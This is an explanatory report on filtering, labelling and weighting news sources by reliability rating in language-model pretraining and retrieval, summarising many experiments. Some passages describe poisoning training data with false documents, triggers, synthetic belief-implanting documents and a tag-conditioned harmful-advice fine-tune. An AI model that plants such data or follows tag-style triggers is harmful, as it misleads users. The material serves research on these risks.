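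Experiments on single facts show more clearly that the content of pretraining data matters. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to a particular fact at intermediate points in pretraining. Adding them generally helped the model learn the fact, and removing them generally hindered it. But some models didn't learn the fact even when documents were added, and some learned it even when documents were removed. Filtering out most pages that contain a falsehood would probably make a model less likely to repeat it, but the model might still do so.

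A direct test would need at least three models of the same design, trained on equal amounts of text. One would use the full corpus, and another would leave out low-rated sites. The third would leave out an equal number of randomly chosen pages on the same topics, to separate the effect of reliability from the effect of training on less text about politics or health. The researchers would need to ask the models about claims that low-rated sites spread, because ordinary knowledge tests include few of them.

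### Effects on a model's politics

Because right-leaning sites have lower average ratings, a filter could also change the politics of the training data. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied the effects of such a change by further pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then measured each model's responses to 62 political statements.

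The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on, but most of the shifts were small. On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on news articles moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points, and training on Reddit posts moved it by an average of 1.60. The largest reported shift, from 2.97 to −3.03, followed training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

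The team also fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation in a standard PolitiFact dataset. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which weights true and false items equally.

| Extra pretraining | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |
| Partisan models combined | 90.9% |

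Left-leaning and right-leaning models were better at catching misinformation from outlets on the opposite side and worse at catching it from outlets on their own. Feng and colleagues conclude that a mix of perspectives improves detection. They may be right, but combining several classifiers often raises accuracy whatever their politics, and they did not compare their mix with a combination of non-partisan models. The news articles came from established outlets, so the experiment tested partisanship rather than unreliability.

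A later study of larger models' training data, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), used language models to classify 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, labelling 3.84 per cent left-leaning and 2.17 per cent right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. Across three model families, the models' positions on eight policy issues correlated at 0.88 with the positions that prevailed in the training data. This finding is only correlational, but it fits with what Feng's team found by changing the data directly.

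A rating filter would probably change that ratio only moderately. If it removed a fifth of Dolma 3's right-leaning documents and none of the left-leaning ones, the ratio would rise to 2.2. The Pile, an older public corpus, already has a ratio of 2.55. Ceron and colleagues found very similar positions on the eight issues across the pretraining corpora they studied, despite such differences in the ratio. The loss of particular arguments or sources may matter more than the ratio, but no one has measured that loss for a rating filter.

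### Reputable publishers block more crawlers

Reliable sites are more likely than unreliable ones to try to keep their content out of AI training data. Publishers can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, although compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) collected these files from sites that MBFC rated as highly credible or as sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

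Common Crawl's crawler matters most for corpora like Dolma 3. By May 2025, 48 per cent of the reputable sites in the study barred it, compared with 3 per cent of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites made up 17 per cent of the study's sites that were still online, but would make up about 27 per cent of those the crawler could visit if it obeyed every ban.

That calculation counts sites rather than pages, and it exaggerates the effect on existing corpora. Common Crawl applies a publisher's ban only when it visits the site, so its archive still holds articles it collected before the ban. Bans affect recent news more. Some sites also refuse crawlers' requests regardless of what their robots.txt file says, and the gap between the two groups can disappear when these refusals are measured. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused requests identified as coming from Anthropic's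 ClaudeBot.

Higher-rated sites use robots.txt to bar AI crawlers more often than low-rated sites do, so without a filter the low-rated share of new text could keep growing. This makes filtering more attractive, but a filter cannot supply the reporting that publishers withhold. If a recent event was covered mainly by sites that bar crawlers, the filtered data might contain only reprints, unrated pages or nothing about it. A developer who wants reliable coverage of such events may need to pay publishers for access.

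### Small amounts of false text

The coverage estimate would understate a filter's value if a small amount of false text could do disproportionate harm. If a rare medical treatment appeared on 1,000 pages of a corpus the size of Dolma 3's web mix, and 200 of those pages were false, the false pages would be about one in 16 million pages in the corpus but a fifth of the pages that mention the treatment.

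Several research teams have added false documents to training data to study the effects. Earlier work often planted a trigger, a phrase that sets off the unwanted behaviour. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that training models on misinformation collected from Facebook affected their responses on the topic without any such phrase. The paper also describes a 2025 study of medical data by Alber and colleagues, who compared models trained with false text to matching models trained without it. Clinicians judged the harm in passages without knowing which model had produced them.

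These experiments show that false training text can change what a model writes, but they don't show that filtering sites by rating would prevent this. Facebook is a single domain with posts of every quality, so a site-wide score can't separate its misinformation from the rest. Unrated sites pose the same problem on a larger scale, and someone who wanted to plant false text in a corpus could register a new domain that no one had rated. A filter would help most against falsehoods that appear mainly on sites with well-established bad ratings, and least against a deliberate attack.

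### Whether a model must see falsehoods to recognise them

Some exposure to bad text may be useful. In experiments by Longpre's team, models pretrained without toxic pages produced less toxic text but were also worse at detecting it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The best detectors were pretrained on a corpus from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic pages. By analogy, a model pretrained without conspiracy sites might fail to recognise a conspiracy theory when a user asks about one.

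The analogy is imperfect because toxicity is usually visible in the wording. A false claim about a vaccine can look just like a true one, and a model needs to know the facts to tell them apart. Reading more text does not reliably teach a model to do this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pretraining on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between what is true and what merely sounds true, rather than improving steadily.

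A blocklist of low-rated sites would still leave many falsehoods in the corpus, because most of the text comes from unrated sources and reputable outlets quote false claims to debunk them. The objection that filtering deprives a model of examples of falsehoods is stronger against an allowlist, which would also remove the unrated text. It is also stronger for a model used to moderate content or trace the spread of a rumour, which needs examples of how unreliable sites write and what they claim. For those uses, a developer has reason to keep pages from low-rated sites and label their source.

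## Labelling documents by source instead of removing them

A developer can label pages from low-rated sites instead of deleting them. Adding web addresses to pretraining text has made training more efficient in several experiments, but there is little evidence that it makes models more truthful. A label also may not stop a model from learning falsehoods, since models have learned plausible false claims even from documents that opened with a warning.

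### How a source label works

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a document with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the training procedure minimises the loss

*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the developer puts a label *c* in front of the document, the loss becomes

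*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The sum usually leaves out the label's own tokens, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it.

Suppose half the pages about a herbal remedy come from reliable sites and half from unreliable ones. The remedy does not work, and 90 per cent of the reliable pages report this, but only 20 per cent of the unreliable ones do. A model trained on these pages without labels would learn to call the remedy ineffective about 55 per cent of the time. With labels, it could learn the two rates separately, and the developer could then put the "reliable" label before a user's question to get the 90 per cent rate. If the developer left out the label and the question's wording gave no clue about the type of source, the rate would be about 55 per cent again.

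The label can be a reliability rating or the page's web address. Every page in a web crawl has an address, including pages from sites that no one has rated.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent. The last stage matters because a model that saw domain names throughout training did much worse than a standard model when tested without them.

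Models of all four sizes improved. The researchers tested the 1.6-billion-parameter model in most detail, training it on 160 billion tokens:

| Training method | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, on pages chosen by a quality classifier | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, on 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With domain names | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The labelled model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more data across ten tests, so labelling made training more efficient. Most of the tests measure general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, directly concerns truthfulness.

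The labelled model's TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points, but the standard model gained 2.6 points just from training on more text. Gao's team trained each model once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.5 points. The 0.7-point gap between the two models could easily be chance. TruthfulQA is also a weak test of how models handle the political and medical claims that low-rated sites spread.

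The model may not have learned anything about reliability. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, although the strings carried none of the meaning of a name like Wikipedia. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may only organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are good. Developers would have reason to expect more truthful answers only if the first explanation is right.

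### Which labels help, and when

Later work found that the benefit depends on the type of label and on how researchers test the model. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested them on nine general benchmarks, none of which measured truthfulness. Labelling pages with their full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when each test question came with five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without examples. The researchers also tried Gao's two-stage method and found no improvement, perhaps because their data, model and testing software differed from Gao's.

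In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label, again with five worked examples per question:

| Label before each document | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score with 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score with about 25 levels | 47.3 |

The quality scores are the closest thing in these experiments to a reliability rating, but they measure how educational a page is, not how accurate, and they vary from page to page, unlike site ratings. Still, the detailed score helped and the coarse one did not, which suggests that a developer should label pages with a rater's full 0–100 score instead of "reliable" or "unreliable". A model trained with both the address and the detailed quality score, each helpful alone, learned faster at first but ended up about level with the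 unlabelled one.

Training with labels can even harm a model's performance if the developer leaves them out when the model is in use. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. For the models trained with labels, half of the training strings had a label describing the grammar and half had a blank one. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new, unlabelled string and counted how often it produced a grammatical completion.

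| Symbols given | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

The model trained with full labels had become poor at working out the grammar from a few symbols. This may be why web addresses helped Fan's models only when the prompt included worked examples. Chatbot users often ask one-sentence questions, so a developer who trains with labels would probably have to supply a label with every question. But real language is much richer than these grammars, and Fan's models did not get noticeably worse on short prompts.

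### Supplying a favourable label

The label changes a model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7 per cent with no web address, 60.9 per cent with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6 per cent with that of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. A trivia site's name suggests short quiz answers as well as accurate ones, so some of the improvement may come from the style of the answers.

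A developer can also exaggerate a label's influence. For each possible next token, the software calculates one score with the label, *s*<sub>*c*</sub>, and one without it, *s*<sub>0</sub>, then combines them:

*s* = *s*<sub>0</sub> + γ(*s*<sub>*c*</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

When γ is 0, the model ignores the label. At 1 the label has its normal effect, and higher values amplify it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave a model a label for personal blogs about fashion and asked it to complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. With γ at 4, the model wrote that "he wore too much jewelry". A label pulls an answer towards all the typical features of its group of documents, not just their level of accuracy.

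Evidence on quality labels is mixed. The researchers put "Quality Score: 5" before 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts, amplified its effect, and had GPT-4o grade the results from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including correctness. On health, the model trained with quality labels improved from 8.20 to 8.69, while a model trained without them got slightly worse. On history, the model trained without labels improved more, from 5.52 to 7.04, while the model trained with them went from 5.36 to 6.45. Telling a model to be accurate might therefore achieve some of the same effect without labelled training.

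### Whether models learn to trust a tag

Labels would be more useful if a model learned less from sources that had proved unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

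In the first stage, the model was trained on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of whom each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model was trained only on new statements about new aliases, some with each tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements had carried the first tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model must have carried it over from the first.

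The experiment is a proof of concept. It covered only 4,000 people, with six questions about each, and its tags were either always reliable or always unreliable. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for larger models. But on one test, the model learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and when they combined the two stages, the model learned more from the reliable tag. If the first pattern held in pretraining, text from unrated sites could influence a model as much as text from highly rated ones.

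Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When the tags were right half the time, they made no difference. When they were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on false statements with the good tag than on true statements with the bad one. Real ratings are much less informative. In Park's study of political articles, high-rated sources were only slightly more accurate than low-rated ones, so training on such data would do little to teach a model that the rating matters.

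"Reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with the rest of the training data. A set of conspiracy sites that support one another could meet that standard, and the researchers warn that such material could poison a model.

### Whether a warning stops a model from learning a falsehood

Stating that a document is false is a stronger warning than any reliability rating, but it often fails to stop a model from believing the document. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on synthetic documents that supported false claims. They used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false.

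The warnings made the model less likely to accept blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, including invented recent events and technical errors such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still answered later questions as if their claims were true.

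The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference either. The model learned a claim about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

These conditions were harsher than ordinary pretraining. The documents on each claim all agreed, and the model saw no competing set of accurate documents with a better label. The model typically accepted a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, more than many false stories would have in a corpus. Krasheninnikov's model had evidence that one tag was worse than the other, but it still learned something from the unreliable statements in the first stage. Both experiments suggest that a bad label may reduce but not eliminate what a model learns from a page.

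One method did stop the model from absorbing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the material as conversations that instructed the model to pretend the claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, which is the form web pages take.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to confine harmful behaviour, rather than false facts, to a labelled context. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely when a special tag is present. They then fine-tuned it, with the tag present, to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice. Without the tag, it gave such advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent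 for a model not trained on the documents.

The separation was incomplete, because prompts similar to the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the tag. The method also did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Plainly instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning worked at least as well.

A developer can also let a model read a passage without training it to reproduce the passage. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method in which a classifier marks risky passages and the training procedure leaves their tokens out of the loss. The model still uses those passages to predict the text that follows. This could suit an article that quotes a false claim and then debunks it, but a developer could not tell from a site rating where the quotation begins and ends. Masking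 whole pages from low-rated sites would have the same result as deleting them, because none of their tokens would count toward the loss.

### Labelling compared with deletion

Labelling loses less knowledge than removal because it keeps the sound articles from low-rated sources, which outnumbered the flawed ones by two to one in Park's study. But most of the flawed articles mixed truth with exaggeration or left out context. Such claims are usually plausible, and warnings did least to stop plausible falsehoods. Removing the pages guarantees that the model does not learn these claims from them, though it may still find them elsewhere.

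Labelling is easier to reverse than removal in one respect, because a developer can change or drop the label before a question without retraining the model. Revising the ratings is harder. If the developer labelled *Bild* as reliable and its score later fell below the threshold, the model would keep what it had learned from the old label. Training with web addresses instead avoids this problem, since the developer could decide afterwards which addresses to supply. However, anyone who can put text before a prompt could also supply the label for unreliable sources. Removing those sources from the training data avoids this risk.

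Labelling documents with their web addresses also keeps raters' judgments out of the training data, although the developer still needs some basis for choosing a favourable address to supply with questions. Rating labels add those judgments to the data, but this is less drastic than deletion because a misjudged site's articles remain available. If the developer then supplies a "reliable" label with every question, the answers will lean towards what highly rated sites write. Right-leaning sites have lower average ratings, so the label could shift the political slant of a model's answers as well as their accuracy.

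None of these experiments labelled documents with reliability ratings from NewsGuard or a similar organisation, so none compared such labels with deletion. The test of filtering proposed earlier could make that comparison with one more model, trained on the full corpus with rating labels and questioned with and without a favourable label. The researchers would also need to repeat the questions after fine-tuning the model as a chatbot, because Gao's team did not study whether the effects of labels persist after fine-tuning.

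## Experiments that filter or weight retrieved sources

Researchers have tested source filtering more often in retrieval than in pretraining. Some report large gains, but only in experiments where they planted false documents, assigned the reliability scores themselves or deliberately mixed good and bad sources. In the most direct test with real site ratings, removing low-rated sources changed how many answers a model got right by at most one out of 611.

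### How retrieval differs from training

A page from a low-rated site is one of billions in pretraining, but in retrieval the model may read only five or ten pages before it answers, so a single unreliable page can supply a fifth of its evidence. The effect of a filter varies from question to question. It does nothing for a question about a bus timetable if all the retrieved pages come from well-rated sites, but it can replace most of what the model reads about a supposed cancer cure. It can also remove the only page that contains the answer.

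With retrieval filtering, a developer can correct a bad rating without retraining the model, and can show users each source with its rating, so that someone who distrusts the rater can open the page and judge it. Retrieval experiments also need less compute, because the same model can answer the same questions with and without the filter, whereas a pretraining experiment needs a newly trained model for each condition.

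### When three sources disagree

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question and the software finds three sources. Source A is right 90 per cent of the time, B 70 per cent and C 60 per cent. On this question, A's answer is "no", and B's and C's are "yes".

A majority vote returns "yes". A weighted vote counts reliable sources for more. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, give each source the weight

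*v* = *Np* − 1,

where *p* is the source's chance of being right and *N* is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, A's weight is 0.8, B's is 0.4 and C's is 0.2. A outweighs the other two together, so the system answers "no".

That is the better choice. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the outset and the sources make mistakes independently, the probability that A is right is

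(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72.

A developer who used the raw percentages as weights would get "yes", because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to more than 0.9.

Removing C, the weakest source, leaves A and B in disagreement, so the system still needs a way to choose between them. Over many questions, the rules would perform as follows:

| Rule | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
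| Majority vote | 83.4% |
| Weighted vote | 90% |
| Remove C, and follow A if A and B disagree | 90% |
| Remove C, and choose at random if A and B disagree | 80% |

Filtering matches the weighted vote only if the system also has information that A is better than B. Otherwise, filtering does worse than a simple majority vote of all three.

Filtering also wastes information when the sources are closer in quality. If A is right 80 per cent of the time and B and C 70 per cent each, a majority vote and a weighted vote are both right 82.6 per cent of the time. Removing C lowers accuracy to 80 per cent, even if the system follows A in every disagreement.

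These figures all assume that the sources make their mistakes independently, but copying is common on the web. If C copies its stories from B, the two always agree. In the second example, they then outvote A whenever it differs, and the system is right only 70 per cent of the time, less often than A alone. Weighting does not solve this, because the weights reflect how often each source is right, not whether it did its own reporting.

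Real ratings are also much less informative than those in the example. In Park's study of political articles, 75.5 per cent of articles from high-rated sources were sound, compared with 67.9 per cent from low-rated ones. If those percentages were the sources' chances of giving a right answer, the weights would be 0.51 and 0.36, and two low-rated sources would outvote one high-rated source. With only a few documents per question, such weights would rarely change the answer except by breaking ties.

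### Showing the model which documents to trust

A developer can keep every retrieved document and tell the model how much to trust each one. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document as having high, medium or low credibility. Models at the time made limited use of such labels, so the researchers fine-tuned three models on about 15,000 examples in which GPT-3.5 explained the correct answer by referring to the documents and their labels.

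Only one of the seven test sets concerned unreliable sources. It had 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, each with a real news article and one or more fake ones. The researchers had language models write the fakes to support wrong answers. They rated the real news sites as highly reliable and the fakes as unreliable, so the ratings were correct by design. The table shows the scores when three quarters of the documents were fake, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

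| Model | No labels | Low-credibility documents removed | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 22.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to use labels | – | – | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to use labels | – | – | 61.3% |

Without labels, the three models did worse than guessing because the fake articles led them to particular wrong answers. Labels helped all three, and fine-tuning helped much more. Some of the gain from fine-tuning came from practice at answering questions, since a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on similar material without labels scored roughly a third.

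Removing low-credibility documents helped less than labelling them, which is surprising, because removal should have left only real news. One possible reason is that the filter could discard genuine articles with low relevance scores, because Pan's team set each document's credibility to the lowest of its scores for relevance, recency and source.

Removal did better than labelling on a test set of 321 questions about recent events, where many of the documents were out of date. ChatGPT's score rose from 57.9 to 76.9 per cent with removal, but only to 67.3 per cent with labelling. It is easier to establish that an article is old than that its source is unreliable.

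The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B gained an average of 14.4 points on three sets of general-knowledge questions when the researchers replaced the software's labels with perfect ones, which marked the passages that held the evidence as high and everything else as low. Site ratings are far from perfect labels for single articles, so they would probably raise scores much less. For models without the special training, a ten-level scale led to lower scores than the three-level one in 12 of 16 comparisons. In pretraining, by contrast, Fan and colleagues had found a detailed quality score more useful than a coarse one.

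*CrAM* (2024) describes a method that works inside the model. Language models use many units called attention heads to set how much each earlier word influences the next one. The method finds the most influential heads and reduces the weight they give to documents with low credibility scores. On two datasets, this improved the rate of exactly correct answers by over 20 per cent compared with ordinary retrieval.

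According to Hwang and colleagues, the credibility scores in *CrAM* came from a language model's own knowledge rather than from site ratings. They object that retrieval is meant to supply what the model does not know. *CrAM* also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents another developer's model could not normally use it. Two later methods don't use site ratings either. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the other documents, and *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a language model score each document from 0 to 10.

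### Ranking and voting by source

A simpler method changes the order of the search results. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source type. They chose the weights themselves, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48 to 72 per cent.

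The method did much less against ten misleading documents the researchers had planted, although all ten had low-scoring source types. Their share of the top five results fell only from 32 to 28 per cent, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The experiment measured which documents the software retrieved, not whether a model's answers improved.

Hwang and colleagues did measure answers. Their system estimates each source's reliability by comparing the sources with one another. It starts by giving all sources equal weight and collects each one's answers to a set of test questions. It treats the answer with the most weighted support as correct, and a source's reliability is the share of its answers that match. These reliability scores become the new weights, and the system repeats the vote until the weights stop changing much. To answer a user's question, it takes a weighted vote among the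 four most reliable sources that have relevant information.

The main experiment used artificial sources. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased Wikipedia passages to make true documents and wrote false ones to go with them, and the researchers decided how reliable each source would be. In the hardest version, good sources were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with nine sources, on a standard set of questions called Natural Questions:

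| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| Majority vote | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| Weighted vote, estimated reliability | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote, true reliability | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

Weighting was no more accurate than a majority vote when there was one bad source. With seven bad sources, it raised accuracy from 33 to 56 per cent, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones.

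That success depends on the sources making their errors independently. The researchers built each source separately and picked one of nine wrong answers at random whenever a source was wrong, so the bad sources rarely agreed. If seven of the nine sources had repeated the same falsehood, the first vote would have counted it as correct, and the system would have rated those seven as the most reliable. Journalists' ratings have an advantage here because they do not depend on how many sites repeat a story.

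The team also tried the estimation step on two politicians and an account on X. The estimates came within 8 percentage points of the reliability implied by fact-checks, but the team did not test whether these estimates improve answers.

### A test with real site ratings

Some earlier work used real ratings but did not settle whether they improve answers. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained software to sort 91,632 articles into credible, unreliable and fact-checked. With MBFC's site scores as an input, it was right up to 94.4 per cent of the time. But the researchers had labelled the articles largely by outlet, so a site score was almost certain to predict the labels.

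Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a much more direct test in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. The 611 questions for which GPT-4 found documents on both sides became the CONFACT dataset. In one example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron.

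The researchers looked up the sites' MBFC ratings and tried three ways of using them. Filtering removed documents from low-credibility sites before the software chose five paragraphs for the model to read. Weighting added 0.8 times a site's credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score. The third method didn't change how paragraphs were chosen, but gave the model a description of each one's source.

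| Use of MBFC's ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Filtering | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weighting | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Source descriptions | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

A program that always answered "no" would score 79.5 per cent, because "no" was the correct answer to 486 of the 611 questions. Only Mistral's result with source descriptions is higher than that in the table. A majority vote over the paragraphs also scored about 80 per cent, apparently by answering "no" almost every time.

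With filtering, Llama and Mistral each answered one more question correctly, but filtering did not increase Qwen's total. Weighting lowered the accuracy of all three models. Ge and colleagues explain that a highly credible site may lack the paragraph that answers the question, so a ranking that rewards credibility can push out better evidence. They also warn that filtering can remove evidence a model needs to recognise a misleading claim.

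Source descriptions raised accuracy in all three models by 0.8 to 2.3 points, though chance could account for part of a gain that small. Asking Llama to reason step by step, without any source information, raised its accuracy more, from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent. Adding the descriptions then raised it only to 78.1 per cent. Asking the other two models to reason step by step made them less accurate.

Filtering may have had little effect because it removed few sources. MBFC does not rate every site, so a filter that relies only on its ratings cannot catch unreliable sites that MBFC has not rated. To fill the gaps, Ge's team had a language model research each unrated source on the web and describe it, then converted the description into a rating. Filtering with these extra ratings lowered Llama's accuracy to 67.1 per cent and Mistral's to 75.5 per cent. In a separate check, the rating software agreed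 with human labels only 70 per cent of the time.

Source descriptions did not clearly help people either. Four researchers judged claims from the dataset and were right 49.5 per cent of the time without source information and 50.3 per cent of the time with MBFC's descriptions. The test used only 20 claims, too few to detect a modest benefit.

The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were much weaker than today's. They may have been worse at using source information, although GPT-4o showed no clear advantage when Ge's team tried it. The experiment also did not test commercial assistants, which have their own search and ranking systems.

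### Whether models can judge sources themselves

A model that already knew which sites to trust would need outside ratings less. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five models judge the authority of websites. It compared their judgments with PageRank, which scores a site higher when many important sites link to it, so the test measured the sites' prominence more than their accuracy. The best model, Qwen3-32B, produced rankings that correlated with PageRank at 0.75 when it saw only the sites' names. Adding text from the pages lowered the correlation to 0.70.

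The researchers then tested whether this knowledge improves answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and paired each with ten web documents. Each model scored the documents on relevance, on usefulness for answering the question, or on the authority of the source, which it judged from the web address alone. It then answered from the three highest-scoring documents.

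| Model | All ten documents | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points, too large a gain to attribute to chance even with only 120 questions. Filtering by relevance lowered accuracy for four of the five models, which suggests that misleading pages often closely matched the questions.

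The conditions favoured an authority filter, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation and deliberately mixed documents from prominent and obscure sites. The filter would have less to remove where a search engine already favours prominent sites. The models also had an advantage over the MBFC filter in CONFACT, because they could score any address they saw. The experiment is good evidence that knowing something about sources can help, but it does not show that professional ratings would help as much, since the researchers did not test any.

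Authority is also different from reliability. The models scored government sites much higher than PageRank did, and Yao's team considers the higher scores correct because small official sites attract few links. Qwen3-32B gave the top score of 9 to the education department site of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, although the site's PageRank was only 2. The department may be the best source for school term dates, but it is a poor source on how the state treats Uyghur pupils.

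### What a default score does to unrated sources

*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Nnolim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the 2025 round of TREC, an evaluation of search technology. The task was to write reports that help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy. The system ranked web pages for each question, used a language model to check their relevance, and looked up each site in the aggregate ratings of Lin and colleagues. It gave every unrated site a score of zero. The strictest setting kept the top three relevant pages that scored at least 0.7.

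An unlisted site therefore got the lowest score on the scale, the same as Natural News. The threshold also excluded some well-known outlets, such as MSNBC, but the default score for unlisted sites probably excluded far more pages, since most websites are unrated.

Alwasiak and colleagues submitted only one version of their system, so the results cannot show whether the trust filter improved the reports. They found that re-ranking the pages by relevance also raised the average trust score. Since unlisted sites counted as zero, the increase may only mean that better-known sites moved up the ranking.

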